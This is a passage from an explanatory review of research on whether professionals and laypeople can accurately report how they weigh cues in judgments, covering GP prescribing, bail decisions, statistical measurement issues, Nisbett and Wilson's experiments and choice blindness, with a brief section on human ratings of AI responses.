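Some groups have described their policies much better than the Plymouth doctors did. In *The impact of feedback on inter-rater agreement and self insight*, Luckett and Hirst (1989) studied performance evaluation decisions. They gave one group no feedback and told the other three the correct results, how the cues related to the correct judgment, or both. Harries reports that the average correlations between stated and measured weights in the four groups were 0.76, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.86. Feedback brought judges closer to the official weighting of the cues, but self-insight was high in every group and had no clear relation to feedback.

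An official weighting may help explain these scores, because people who follow a fixed rule can report their weights accurately by stating the rule. The Plymouth GPs had no such rule. Even so, the result shows that people can sometimes report weights accurately when researchers ask for numbers, so the method doesn't inevitably produce findings of poor self-insight.

Stated weights also predicted judgments of applications well when there were few cues. Harries summarizes a 1975 study in which Cook and Stewart asked faculty members and graduate students to judge 50 applications for financial aid from three cues, and 50 applications to graduate school from seven. Among the 21 judges who divided 100 points between the cues, the stated weights explained 75 percent of the variance in the financial aid judgments, nearly as much as the 79 percent explained by an equation fitted to their judgments.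 With seven cues, the figures were 58 and 73 percent.

However, fewer cues don't always make for more accurate reports. Reilly and Doherty found in 1992 that students judging potential roommates showed more self-insight with 12 cues than with six. The number of cues a person ignores may matter more. People who spread their points evenly across the cues will look insightful if they used them all, but much less so if the researcher adds several that they don't use.

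Financial forecasts give another favorable result, though the judges were 47 graduate business students. They estimated percentage price changes for 50 securities and showed statistically significant insight into how they weighted the information. A linear model explained little of the variance in their estimates, so their policies can't have been especially easy to describe.

Self-insight also varied widely between individuals. In the Plymouth cholesterol task, the standard deviation of the doctors' correlations was 0.16. If the scores were spread roughly symmetrically, about two-thirds of the doctors fell between 0.50 and 0.82. When a doctor's stated weights predicted their cholesterol decisions well, they also tended to predict that doctor's migraine decisions better. These doctors may have been more regular in their decisions without being more self-aware, since Harries found that stated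 weights predicted best for doctors whose decisions a linear equation fitted well.

More recent work shows that doctors can weigh the same information very differently. Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, asked 28 Irish GPs to judge 34 versions of one patient with chronic back pain that differed in mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain. When the doctors judged how severe the case was, one put 98 percent of the measured weight on current pain and another put 90 percent on mobility. None gave motivation the most weight, but 39 percent did when they judged the risk of future disability.

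Dwyer and colleagues measured the weights doctors used, but didn't test whether the doctors knew them. Their results show that an accurate report would have to be specific to both the doctor and the judgment. A GP who described how doctors generally assess back pain would often be wrong about their own policy, and even a doctor who knew exactly how they judged severity could be wrong about how they judged future risk.

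### Decisions on paper and decisions in court

Most of these studies use decisions on invented cases to measure how a professional decides. Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, tested whether this works for judges who set bail, the money an accused person must pay to stay out of jail before trial. They compared decisions in two settings but didn't ask the judges for their reasons or weights, so their results don't measure self-insight.

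In the first setting, 18 judges in San Diego each read eight invented robbery cases and wrote down the bail they would set. The cases varied in four ways: the defendant's criminal record, the defendant's ties to the area (such as a job and family), the defense attorney's bail recommendation, and the district attorney's (the prosecutor's). Local ties mattered most, with judges setting bail roughly $1,100 higher for defendants with weak ties. They set it about $600 higher for those with a prior felony. They also followed the district attorney's recommendation to some extent, but the defense attorney's had no significant effect.

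These are sensible priorities, since bail is meant to make sure people return for trial. For the second setting, observers sat in on 106 real hearings before five of the same judges and recorded the same four cues and the severity of the crime. In court, the judges set bail almost entirely in line with the district attorney's recommendation. Criminal record and local ties added nothing to the prediction once the equation included the two attorneys' recommendations. A weighted sum of the five cues explained 80 percent of the variance in bail, or 94 percent without the four murder cases.

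The real hearings covered a wider range of crimes and sums than the invented cases. Ebbesen and Konecni therefore repeated the analysis on only the 63 hearings whose cues matched the levels in the invented cases, and again only the district attorney's recommendation had a significant effect. They suggest the judges may have wanted to look unbiased to the college student who brought them the survey.

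It isn't certain from the hearings whether the judges were following the district attorney or the probation department. Each judge also had a file with the probation department's recommendation, which the researchers left out of their analysis because people rarely mentioned it in court. In the few hearings where someone did, it was for the same amount as the district attorney's. In either case, local ties had far less direct influence in court than on paper.

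Suppose one of these judges had said after the survey that local ties mattered most. That would have been a good description of how the judges as a group handled the invented cases, but a poor one of how they set bail in real cases. A researcher who had seen only the invented cases would have credited the judge with self-insight.

Invented cases aren't always this misleading, since rheumatologists rated patients described on paper much as they had rated their own. The bail study also doesn't undermine the Plymouth comparison, because the ratings and measured weights in Plymouth concerned the same decisions. The comparison doesn't show whether the ratings or the weights describe what the doctors did in their own practices.

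### What "moderate" means in numbers

Harries calls the usual level of self-insight moderate because average correlations between stated and measured weights are reliably above zero but well below 1. In the studies tabulated in the thesis, the averages range from 0.20 to about 0.73. (The top figure is listed as 0.92 on a transformed scale called Fisher's *z*.) Both extremes come from students, who judged jobs in one case and potential roommates in the other. The Plymouth doctors, at 0.66 to 0.69, were near the top of this range, and the groups Luckett and Hirst studied were above it.

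A doctor can badly misjudge how much some cues matter and still reach a correlation of this size. Suppose that five cues have 50, 25, 15, 10 and 0 percent of the influence on a doctor's decisions. The doctor divides 100 points among them, giving 35, 10, 25, 15 and 15 in the same order. The correlation between the two sets of numbers is 0.69, the same as the average in the migraine task. The doctor correctly names the most important cue but gives the second most important the fewest points, fewer even than the cue with no influence.

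A high correlation doesn't rule out overclaiming either. The invented doctor who gave 20 of 100 points to cue C, which had no effect, would still have a correlation above 0.99. Correlation depends on the pattern of highs and lows, so it drops only slightly when a report spreads the points too evenly. If that had been the Plymouth doctors' only error, their correlations would have been much higher than 0.69.

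They must therefore also have put some cues in the wrong order. Harries compared only the rankings of the cues and found an average correlation of 0.59 for cholesterol and 0.64 for migraine. A perfect correlation was not achievable, because about nine of the 13 cues had measured weights that were hard to tell from zero, so their order was largely due to chance.

Self-insight can also be measured by how well people's stated weights reproduce their decisions. The Plymouth doctors' stated weights explained 21 percent of the variance in their cholesterol decisions, 36 percent for migraine and 27 percent for HRT. The fitted equations explained roughly twice as much: 42, 64 and 47 percent. Some of that difference comes from fitting the equations to those same decisions, but fitted weights also predicted decisions better than stated ones in the studies Harries cites where researchers tested both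 on held-out cases.

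## How much of the mismatch comes from the way it is measured?

The same person can seem to have good or poor self-insight depending on how researchers calculate a cue's importance. Slovic found this with the two stockbrokers who rated stocks using 11 factors. One of them, Broker A, had chosen these as the fewest factors on which he could comfortably base a recommendation. Each factor had two values, such as a high or low dividend yield, so there were 2,048 possible companies, of which Slovic used a balanced selection of 128. The brokers rated each invented company from 1 (strong recommendation not to buy) to 9 (strong recommendation to buy). Afterwards they divided 100 points among the factors according to how much each had mattered.

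Slovic then calculated each factor's importance in two ways. One index used effect size, how far the average rating moved when the factor changed from one value to the other. The other used variance explained, the share of the total spread in the ratings that went with the factor. Broker A's stated weights were extremely close to the effect-size index, and Broker B's were less close. Both brokers' stated weights were far from the variance index. Broker A's self-insight therefore looked excellent by the first index and poor by the second, although his ratings and stated weights were the same in both comparisons.

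### Effect sizes, variance and correlated cues

The two indices disagree because variance depends on the square of an effect. The earlier three-cue example shows how much difference this makes:

| Cue | Effect | Share of the effects | Effect squared | Share of the squares | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80% | 1,600 | 94% | 50 |
| B | 10 | 20% | 100 | 6% | 30 |
| C | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 20 |

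The doctor has put 30 of the 100 points in the wrong place if we measure by effect size, and 44 if we measure by variance. Using variance also widens the gap between factors in Broker A's real data. A company's near-term prospects shifted his average rating by 2.17 points and its performance over the past year shifted it by 0.43, a ratio of about five to one. The ratio of variance explained was about 26 to one.

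Slovic preferred the effect-size index partly because experts ought to have some insight into their own weighting. Using that reason to argue that experts have insight would be circular. A better reason is that someone who asks how much a factor influenced a decision probably wants to know how far it moved the decision, and few people would answer in squared units.

Squaring can't explain all of the mismatch, though. It never changes the order of the cues, and a weight of zero stays zero, so the doctor's 20 points for C overstate C's influence on either index. The Plymouth comparisons used standardized regression weights, which aren't squared, so the GPs' overly even ratings need another explanation.

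Correlations between cues also make indices disagree. Suppose three-quarters of the patients in the example, instead of half, have either both A and B or neither. The doctor rates each kind of patient as before, and the regression weight for B stays at 10 points. But the simple correlation between B and the ratings rises from 0.24 to 0.65, because B now usually comes with A.

*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) reports a study of 14 people whose policies the researchers estimated under three different patterns of correlation among the cues. The unstandardized regression weights didn't change significantly across the patterns, but three other indices did: the simple correlations, the standardized weights, and the semipartial correlations, which measure what a cue contributes beyond what it shares with the others. A person who gave the same accurate description of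 a stable policy each time could therefore score well on any of those three indices with one set of cases and badly with another.

Unstandardized weights can't be ranked when the cues have different units. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking experts for reports in the same units as the weights, such as how many points diabetes adds to the chance of prescribing, instead of importance ratings from 0 to 10, which don't have those units.

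### Cues that fail a significance test

Professionals report using many more cues than they measurably use, but the measured number usually depends on a significance test for each cue. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, objects that a cue can fail the test either because it had no influence or because the study had too few cases to detect its influence. Beckstead knew of no judgment analysis that had reported the *power* of its tests, which is the chance that a test will detect a real influence.

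In one of Beckstead's examples, a judge rated 30 cases described by six cues. One cue had an estimated weight of 0.267, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of 0.146. The weight was 1.83 times its standard error, short of the 2.07 needed for significance, so by the usual rule the judge hadn't used the cue. But if the true weight were exactly 0.267, a study of this size would have only a 0.418 probability of detecting it. With ten more cases of the same kind, the ratio would have been about 2.19, and the cue would have counted as used.

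Statisticians have criticized power calculations made after the fact, as Beckstead acknowledges, because they use the same estimate as the test. A range of plausible values is easier to interpret. With thirty cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for this cue runs from about −0.04 to 0.57, so the judge may have ignored the cue or given it twice the estimated weight.

The number of symptoms an expert appears to use also depends on how strict the statistical test is. Beckstead cites a study of 26 psychiatrists who decided whether to prescribe haloperidol, an antipsychotic, based on eight symptoms. On average, 2.4 symptoms counted as used at a 5 percent significance threshold, 1.9 at 1 percent and 1.0 at 0.1 percent. A psychiatrist who truthfully named two symptoms could therefore be judged accurate at one threshold and judged to have overclaimed at a stricter one.

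Low statistical power may partly explain why the experts in Phelps and Shanteau's experiment appeared to use so few cues when judging photographs. Seven livestock judges rated the breeding quality of female pigs. They appeared to use an average of 10.1 cues when judging 128 written descriptions with 11 independent cues, but only 0.9 when judging photographs of eight pigs, twice each. Phelps and Shanteau attributed the difference to correlations among the features of real pigs, which they thought hid how much information the judges used. But the 16 photograph judgments also gave the significance test much less power than the 128 description judgments. Beckstead recalculated the effect sizes and found that many cues were more strongly related to the judgments of the photographs, where they were not statistically significant, than to those of the descriptions, where they were.

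This doesn't show that the judges also used ten cues with the photographs. If a pig's good features tend to go together, some of those strong relationships may come from other cues, as B's came from A. The experiment changed the number of cases and the correlations at once, so it can't separate their effects. But 0.9 clearly doesn't measure how much information the judges used.

A person who decides less consistently will seem to use fewer cues, so an honest list of what they considered will look more exaggerated. Beckstead calculates that with 160 cases and 19 cues, a cue needs to explain only 0.8 percent of the variance in a person's decisions to pass a strict test if the other cues already explain 90 percent, but 3.9 percent if they explain 50 percent.

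*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes an equation that combined seven cues to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When Rakow and colleagues analyzed its predictions with the same regression they used for human judges, only five cues came out as significant. If a person had made the same predictions and correctly reported using all seven cues, the standard method would have found two cases of overclaiming.

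The same problem affects the Plymouth results. In the cholesterol task, where the threshold was about 0.14, a cue with a true standardized weight of 0.10 would have passed only about three times in ten. If all 31 doctors who cited high blood pressure had given it that weight, it would have passed for about nine of them, close to the actual count of eight. We therefore can't tell from the count whether most of these doctors ignored blood pressure or nearly all of them used it a little.

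When low power hides a minor cue's influence, a GP who rates that cue at 7 out of 10 is still wrong, but has exaggerated a real influence rather than invented one. Beckstead's standard for choosing between models is how well they predict judgments on new cases, which doesn't require deciding which cues count as used. The mismatch remains by that standard, because in the studies Harries cites, fitted weights predicted held-out decisions better than stated weights did.

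### Recognizing a policy instead of describing it

People may also know more about their policies than they can put into numbers. Reilly and Doherty tested this by asking people to recognize their own policies. In their 1989 study, 11 students judged 160 cases with 19 cues each. The students later saw tables of several people's weights, and seven picked out their own. Reilly and Doherty called this an astonishing degree of insight. In their larger study, *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), 77 students judged 100 cases with six or 12 cues, and 35 identified their own policies. Reilly and Doherty suggested that earlier studies had found so little insight because people didn't know how to express it, or because researchers didn't know how to measure it.

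Beckstead objects to how the researchers displayed the policies. Each table showed a person's weights rescaled to add up to 100, with a zero for any cue that failed a significance test at the 1 percent level. Most students said they had looked for the zeros. The pattern of zeros depended on the significance threshold and on how well the equation fitted each student, so a different threshold would have produced different tables and perhaps a different success rate.

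That is a good reason not to treat 35 out of 77 as a measure of how well people know their weights, but a weaker reason to deny that they know anything. The zeros could only help students who had some idea which cues had made little difference to them, and that is a form of self-insight. It is also the form the Plymouth doctors showed most clearly, since the cues they dismissed rarely had much measured weight.

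The Plymouth researchers repeated the test with 32 GPs about ten months after the prescribing task, using bar charts instead of numbers. These doctors could also pick out their own policies. But the charts had a similar flaw, because cues with significant weights had darker bars. Only about four of the 13 bars were dark, so a doctor could have looked for the right few cues and ignored the lengths of the bars.

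According to *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, the GPs were also no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the statistically fitted ones. If the fitted policies had been very different from how the doctors saw their own prescribing, the doctors should have found their stated policies easier to recognize. The two descriptions may therefore seem closer to the doctors than the correlation between them suggests.

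### What the question lets people say

In most self-insight studies, people give one number per cue, which assumes that they weigh all the cues and add them up. Rakow describes a study in which mental health practitioners were offered other descriptions of how they assessed patients, with comparisons to familiar aids such as balance sheets and troubleshooting guides. Many chose descriptions in which what they looked at next depended on what they had found so far, or in which one fact could decide the assessment. Someone who decides that way can't give an accurate set of fixed weights, even if they know exactly how they decide.

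The rating scale also affects the mismatch. A person dividing 100 points among cues has to take points from one to give them to another, and can report that one cue mattered nine times as much as the rest together by giving it 90. With separate ratings from 0 to 10, a person can rate every cue as important. A coarse scale can even rule out the right answer. If scores run from 0 to 3 and any cue that mattered gets at least 1, nobody can report that one cue mattered ten times as much as another.

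People may also change their answers to make a good impression. In 1986 Brookhouse, Guion and Doherty identified this tendency, called social desirability bias, as one source of the discrepancy between stated weights and regression weights. A doctor talking to a medical researcher has a reason to mention blood pressure and family history whether or not they affected the prescription. Such mismatches show that a report is inaccurate, but they don't show what the person privately knows.

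The Plymouth figures make it hard to tell how much this contributed. The cues that doctors most often cited without measurably using them, high blood pressure and family history, are ones a conscientious doctor would think relevant. Doctors would give the same answers whether they wanted to seem thorough or sincerely but mistakenly believed they had used those cues. The difference matters little to someone relying on the doctors' stated reasons, but it matters a great deal for any claim about the limits of self-knowledge.

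### Everyday choices with better models

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tried to correct several of these faults. They criticize studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs and adds all the attributes of an option. Their participants, from the general US population, made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies to watch. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen.

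The researchers fitted six models to each person's choices. One was the full weighted sum, and the other five used shortcuts, alone or in combination: choosing on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts, or noting only which option is better on each attribute. The full weighted sum described 40 percent of participants. Participants then read about each shortcut and rated how well it described them. They also reported their weights in three formats, by rating every attribute on a 100-point scale, ticking the ones they had cared about, and naming the one that had mattered most.

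The average correlation between stated and measured weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. Before publishing, Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision researchers to predict the result for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44. Three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more.

About half of the participants in the home studies based their choices on a single attribute, so they could reach a correlation of 1 by naming it. Without such participants, the average correlations were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for movies. Leaving out the attributes people said they had ignored gave almost the same figures, so knowing what they had ignored doesn't explain the result.

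However, the scoring did little to penalize overclaiming, the error that older studies found most often. The researchers combined each person's three kinds of report according to how well the different models fitted that person's choices. If someone's choices clearly fitted the single-attribute model, their score depended mainly on the one attribute they had named. They could have rated six other attributes as important on the 100-point scale with little effect on their score. Morris and colleagues report similar results with other ways of combining the answers, but the headline correlations do not test whether people overclaim when they rate every cue separately.

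Observers also watched another person's choices and received a bonus for describing them accurately. The people who had made the choices still did better without a bonus, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for movies. So they knew something about their own choices that observers couldn't infer from the choices and general knowledge.

Participants were less accurate about their methods than about their weights. Only 35 to 47 percent correctly reported the whole combination of shortcuts they had used, while 17 percent would be expected to do so by guessing. This supports the concern about weights as a format, because a person can know roughly which factors mattered and still misdescribe how they combined them.

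The task was also easier than most professional decisions. The attributes were laid out in a table, participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the instructions told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The researchers excluded people who failed attention or comprehension checks. Participants also had no professional standard to live up to, so someone who cared only about the size of a home did not have to justify it. Even so, the results overlap with the older ones. The Plymouth doctors' averages of 0.66 to 0.69 fall between those for movies and homes, and are well above what the decision researchers expected.

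Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, reached a much less favorable conclusion. Only 12.9 percent of its 471 participants gave the highest rank to the feature that had most influenced their choices. With nine features, guessing would produce about 11 percent. But each person's nine weights were estimated from only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed about 100. If the measured top feature was often wrong, people who knew their own priorities would still have failed to match it.

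### Stated priorities and feedback for AI systems

Developers train AI systems on people's ratings and also ask users what they want, so researchers have recently compared the two. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from 1,396 people who rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI's responses, such as being factual or creative, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models.

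Chen and colleagues measured the seven qualities in more than one way. One version used features calculated from the text itself, such as the number of figures and capitalized words per 100 words for "factual and informative". People who said a quality was important gave its text feature no more weight than others did (the average link was 0.00). Another version used other participants' opinions of how strong each model was on the quality. With that measure, a quality's weight rose by an average of 0.85 rating points for each standard deviation of stated priority.

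Counting capital letters is a poor way to measure whether a response seems factual, and this explains the mismatch in the text features better than the idea that people don't know what they reward. The positive result has limits, because the opinions describe whole models rather than single responses, and models that people thought strong on one quality tended to seem strong on all of them. But the link disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, so it didn't come only from a general preference for better models.

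The link was also small compared with the influence of length. A response one standard deviation longer than its rivals got 5.56 more rating points. The survey had no question about length, but participants could report something about its influence. Some mentioned length in their written comments, and those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave it less weight in later ones.

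Measuring each person's own weights was much harder. Participants had a median of six conversations, and when Chen and colleagues estimated the weights separately from two halves of a person's conversations, the two sets correlated at only 0.02 on average. The reasons people gave for their choices were far more repeatable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. In data like these, the measured weights are so unreliable that an individual's stated weights could hardly match them.

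Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, collected much more data per person. To study how AI systems could learn people's preferences about who should receive a kidney, they asked members of the public to choose between two invented patients. Each session had 60 comparisons, with eight facts about each patient. When the same comparison came up again, people changed their answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the comparison was harder.

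Participants who completed all five sessions, and so made about 300 choices, also scored how much each fact had influenced them. The most consistent group had the largest gap between their scores and their measured weights. Noise in the decisions can't explain this, because if it were the main cause of mismatch, the most consistent group should have had the smallest gap. Keswani and colleagues think the likely reason for the large gap is that these people relied on very few facts but reported relying on more. The difference between the groups only just reached significance, and it didn't appear when people ranked the facts instead of scoring them. The seven-point scale may also have kept people from saying how heavily they had relied on one or two facts.

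### How much of the gap remains

Noise explains part of the gap among professionals, and the Plymouth cholesterol task can be used to estimate roughly how much. The threshold of 0.14 implies a standard error of about 0.07 for each weight. The fitted equations explained 42 percent of the variance with 13 nearly independent cues, so the average squared weight was about 0.42 ÷ 13, or 0.032. Estimation error accounts for about 0.07², or 0.005, of this, roughly 15 percent. Correcting for that error by dividing the doctors' average correlation of 0.66 by the square root of the remaining 85 percent raises it to about 0.72.

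The correction is larger if most of a doctor's weights had the same sign, because the weights then differ less from one another, so error makes up a larger share of the differences. On plausible assumptions, the corrected figure could approach 0.8. Errors in the measured weights would explain between a sixth and two-fifths of the gap between 0.66 and a perfect correlation. Any random error in the doctors' own ratings would explain more of the gap.

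A corrected correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 is close to what Morris and colleagues found for homes among people who used several attributes. It means that the doctors knew roughly which cues mattered most to them, and that the traditional view that professionals have little self-insight is too harsh. The evidence that the doctors exaggerated small influences is much stronger than the evidence that they claimed to use cues they never used, which is weak because the tests would have missed many small influences. GPs, for example, clearly overrated how much the duration of migraine attacks influenced them, and that comparison involved neither squaring nor a significance test.

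## What do people report when they miss the real cause?

Measurement error can't explain everything the Plymouth GPs got wrong. Psychologists have proposed several sources for their inflated ratings.

A GP might rate family history as important even though it barely affected her prescriptions. She may believe that family history matters in heart disease and assume that it therefore mattered to her decisions. If so, a colleague who never saw those decisions should guess much the same ratings for her. Or she may remember checking family history for many patients, in which case her ratings should match what she looks at, whether or not it changes her mind. She may also have learned part of her policy through practice without becoming aware of it. In that case, some facts she rates as unimportant should still affect her decisions.

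### Shared theories about causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain their responses by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they share with the people around them, rather than by remembering what produced the response. On this view, their reports are accurate when the real cause seems plausible but miss causes that few people would think of.

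In one of their experiments, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer raised it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

Another experiment found overclaiming. The researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students got a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86 percent of those who had read the passage said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted it would have done the same for them.

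Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They also accepted that the passers-by might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that asking about a passage might have suggested that it should have mattered. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) took the concern about suggestive questions further, arguing that their data don't hold up once we allow for participants' guesses about what the experimenter expects.

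In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) defend the stocking shoppers with an argument they credit to Smith and Miller. If shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair that seemed at least as good as the one before, they would end up with the last pair, because all the pairs were identical. They would have compared quality at each step, so "I chose on quality" would correctly describe their rule. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to tell her that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her choice.

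Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the stockings this way, so the defense is only a possibility. Even if they had, their answer to the direct question was wrong. They denied that position affected their choice, but they were more likely to choose a pair if it lay on the right. Their reasons would not have helped anyone who wanted to know what could have changed the choice.

### The same answers from people who weren't there

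Nisbett and Wilson's main evidence for shared theories was that outsiders gave the same explanations as the people who had made the judgments. Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read an applicant's file for a counseling job at a crisis center. They independently varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee during the interview, had been in a serious car accident, and would later meet the reader. Each reader judged the applicant on four qualities, then estimated how each detail had influenced each judgment. Observers who never saw a file answered general versions of the same questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked the person.

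| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' answers | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers agreed with the observers whether the readers were right or wrong. The readers were right about intelligence, where most people know what should count, but the observers were just as accurate, at 0.98.

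These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the researchers could estimate the effect of spilled coffee only by comparing groups of readers. If the coffee had put one reader off far more than the others, her saying so would have counted against the group's accuracy. Each correlation also rests on just five pairs of averages, one for each detail. With so few pairs, a measured correlation of 0.14 is statistically compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91.

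The agreement between readers and observers can also be explained in more than one way. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* objects that using it as evidence that the readers lacked such access confounds the test. When judging intelligence, for example, the readers may have known directly what had influenced them, while the observers guessed correctly.

### What people looked at

Harries tested whether doctors' ratings reflect their attention rather than their decisions. About ten months after the original cholesterol task, 30 of the doctors judged 100 of the same patients again. This time the screen listed the 13 kinds of information, and the doctor pressed a key to reveal the details of each one. The typical doctor looked up between six and seven facts per patient, but only about four had a measurable effect on the average doctor's decisions.

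Harries then compared 19 doctors' original ratings with both patterns. The ratings correlated at 0.65 with how often the doctors looked up each fact, but at only 0.46 with the fact's measured weight in the new task. The comparison left out ten doctors whose policies seemed to have changed since the first task, and one whose decisions the equation fitted badly. It also ignored whether a fact counted for or against prescribing, because looking up a fact doesn't show which way it counted. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, the published version, concludes that what GPs know may be how much they attend to each piece of information.

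Some of the difference between 0.65 and 0.46 is probably due to noise, because key-press counts contain much less error than regression weights. But a correction as large as the one for the original cholesterol task would raise 0.46 only to between 0.50 and 0.56. The doctors' ratings also described their policies no better than the key presses did. Key presses correlated with measured weights at 0.59, and the original ratings correlated with the original measured weights at 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

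A doctor can look at a fact every time and still not be influenced by it, so this account explains overclaiming well. It also explains why omission was rare, since a fact that a doctor never looks at can't affect the decision. However, Harries points out that doctors choose what to look up. They may look up whatever they think ought to matter and later rate it highly for the same reason. A shared idea of good practice would then produce both the key presses and the ratings, and we can't tell from the study whether the ratings came from that idea or from a memory of looking.

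Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments shows that people can pay attention to a cause and still not report it. The researchers had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", which was meant to make them answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the words doubled the rate of intended answers from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect.

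The students had paid attention to the word pairs and remembered them, but left them out of their explanations, presumably because a memorized word seems an unlikely reason to think of a detergent. The facts in the Plymouth task were all plausible reasons for prescribing or not prescribing, so that study could do little to separate the effects of attention and plausibility on what people reported.

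### Policies learned without awareness

Evans, of the Plymouth team, and other colleagues proposed in 2003 that experts have limited self-insight because they learned part of their policies without being aware of it. They tested this on people learning a new task. As Newell and Shanks describe the experiments, participants used results from a set of ability tests, only some of which were relevant, to predict how suitable invented candidates were for an unspecified job. Participants got feedback on 80 to 100 candidates, judged 40 more without it, and then rated each test's relevance from 1 to 7.

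In the second experiment, changing the number of tests, or whether high scores counted for or against a candidate, had large effects on how well people predicted but no effect on how well their ratings separated relevant from irrelevant tests. In two of the three versions of the task, the ratings didn't reliably separate them. Evans and colleagues concluded that the participants' performance came largely from learning they weren't aware of.

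Newell and Shanks think the participants may have forgotten which tests mattered or mixed them up. The ratings came after 40 candidates without feedback, and each session included three job tasks, all with tests labeled A to F. Someone who had known that test C mattered in the first task could easily have confused it with test C in the second.

Lagnado and colleagues (2006), in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, avoided this problem by asking during the task. Participants learned to predict an outcome from four cues, and for every prediction they rated how much they had relied on each cue. The researchers estimated the measured weights from a moving window of recent predictions, so they could follow both sets of weights as people learned. From fairly early on, people distinguished strong cues from weak ones in both their ratings and their predictions. The two sets of weights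 also correlated strongly and positively. Partway through a later study, Speekenbrink and Shanks changed how well the cues predicted the outcome. People adapted, and their reports of how they had adapted matched their predictions.

Asking people about every prediction might make them more aware of their policies. An additional experiment found that the ratings didn't change how accurately people predicted, but they could still have affected what people noticed. Four cues are also much easier to keep track of than 13. So these results show that people can know their weights while they are learning a simple task, and that Evans and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it seemed. They don't show that everything a doctor has learned in 15 years of practice was learned consciously. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) accept that research hasn't established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious",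 but warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences on decisions.

The Plymouth doctors' errors count against unaware learning as the main explanation. If unaware learning were the main cause, the doctors should have given low ratings to many facts that influenced their decisions, but the study found few such facts. Unaware learning could still contribute. It would explain why people don't know their own policy, while attention or a shared theory would explain the reasons they give instead.

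### Reasons for a choice nobody made

People can fluently give reasons for a choice they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per participant, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

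Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Counting what they said in interviews afterwards, they noticed at most 26 percent. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to catch than swaps between similar ones. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations no different from the others in emotion, detail or confidence. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. The researchers call this effect *choice blindness*. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews with the participants ruled out the possibility that they had noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so.

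*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Earlier studies could often show only that a group's reasons didn't match its behavior, whereas a swap can reveal that one person gave a false reason for one choice.

However, a swap is arguably a poor test of introspection. The participants had no true reasons for choosing the photograph in their hands, because they hadn't chosen it. They had also just received strong but false evidence that they had chosen it, from an experimenter they had no reason to distrust. A person in that position will naturally look at the face and work out what must have appealed to them. Johansson and colleagues call the situation "truly anomalous". They consider the radical possibility that people also make up the reasons for their real choices,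 but similar wording doesn't show that, because a true account and an invented one can sound alike.

A few participants, however, described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. They evidently remembered something about their real choice despite the false evidence. So the experiment shows that detail and confidence are poor signs that a reason is true, but it can't show how often people's reasons for real choices are false.

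### What an outsider could guess

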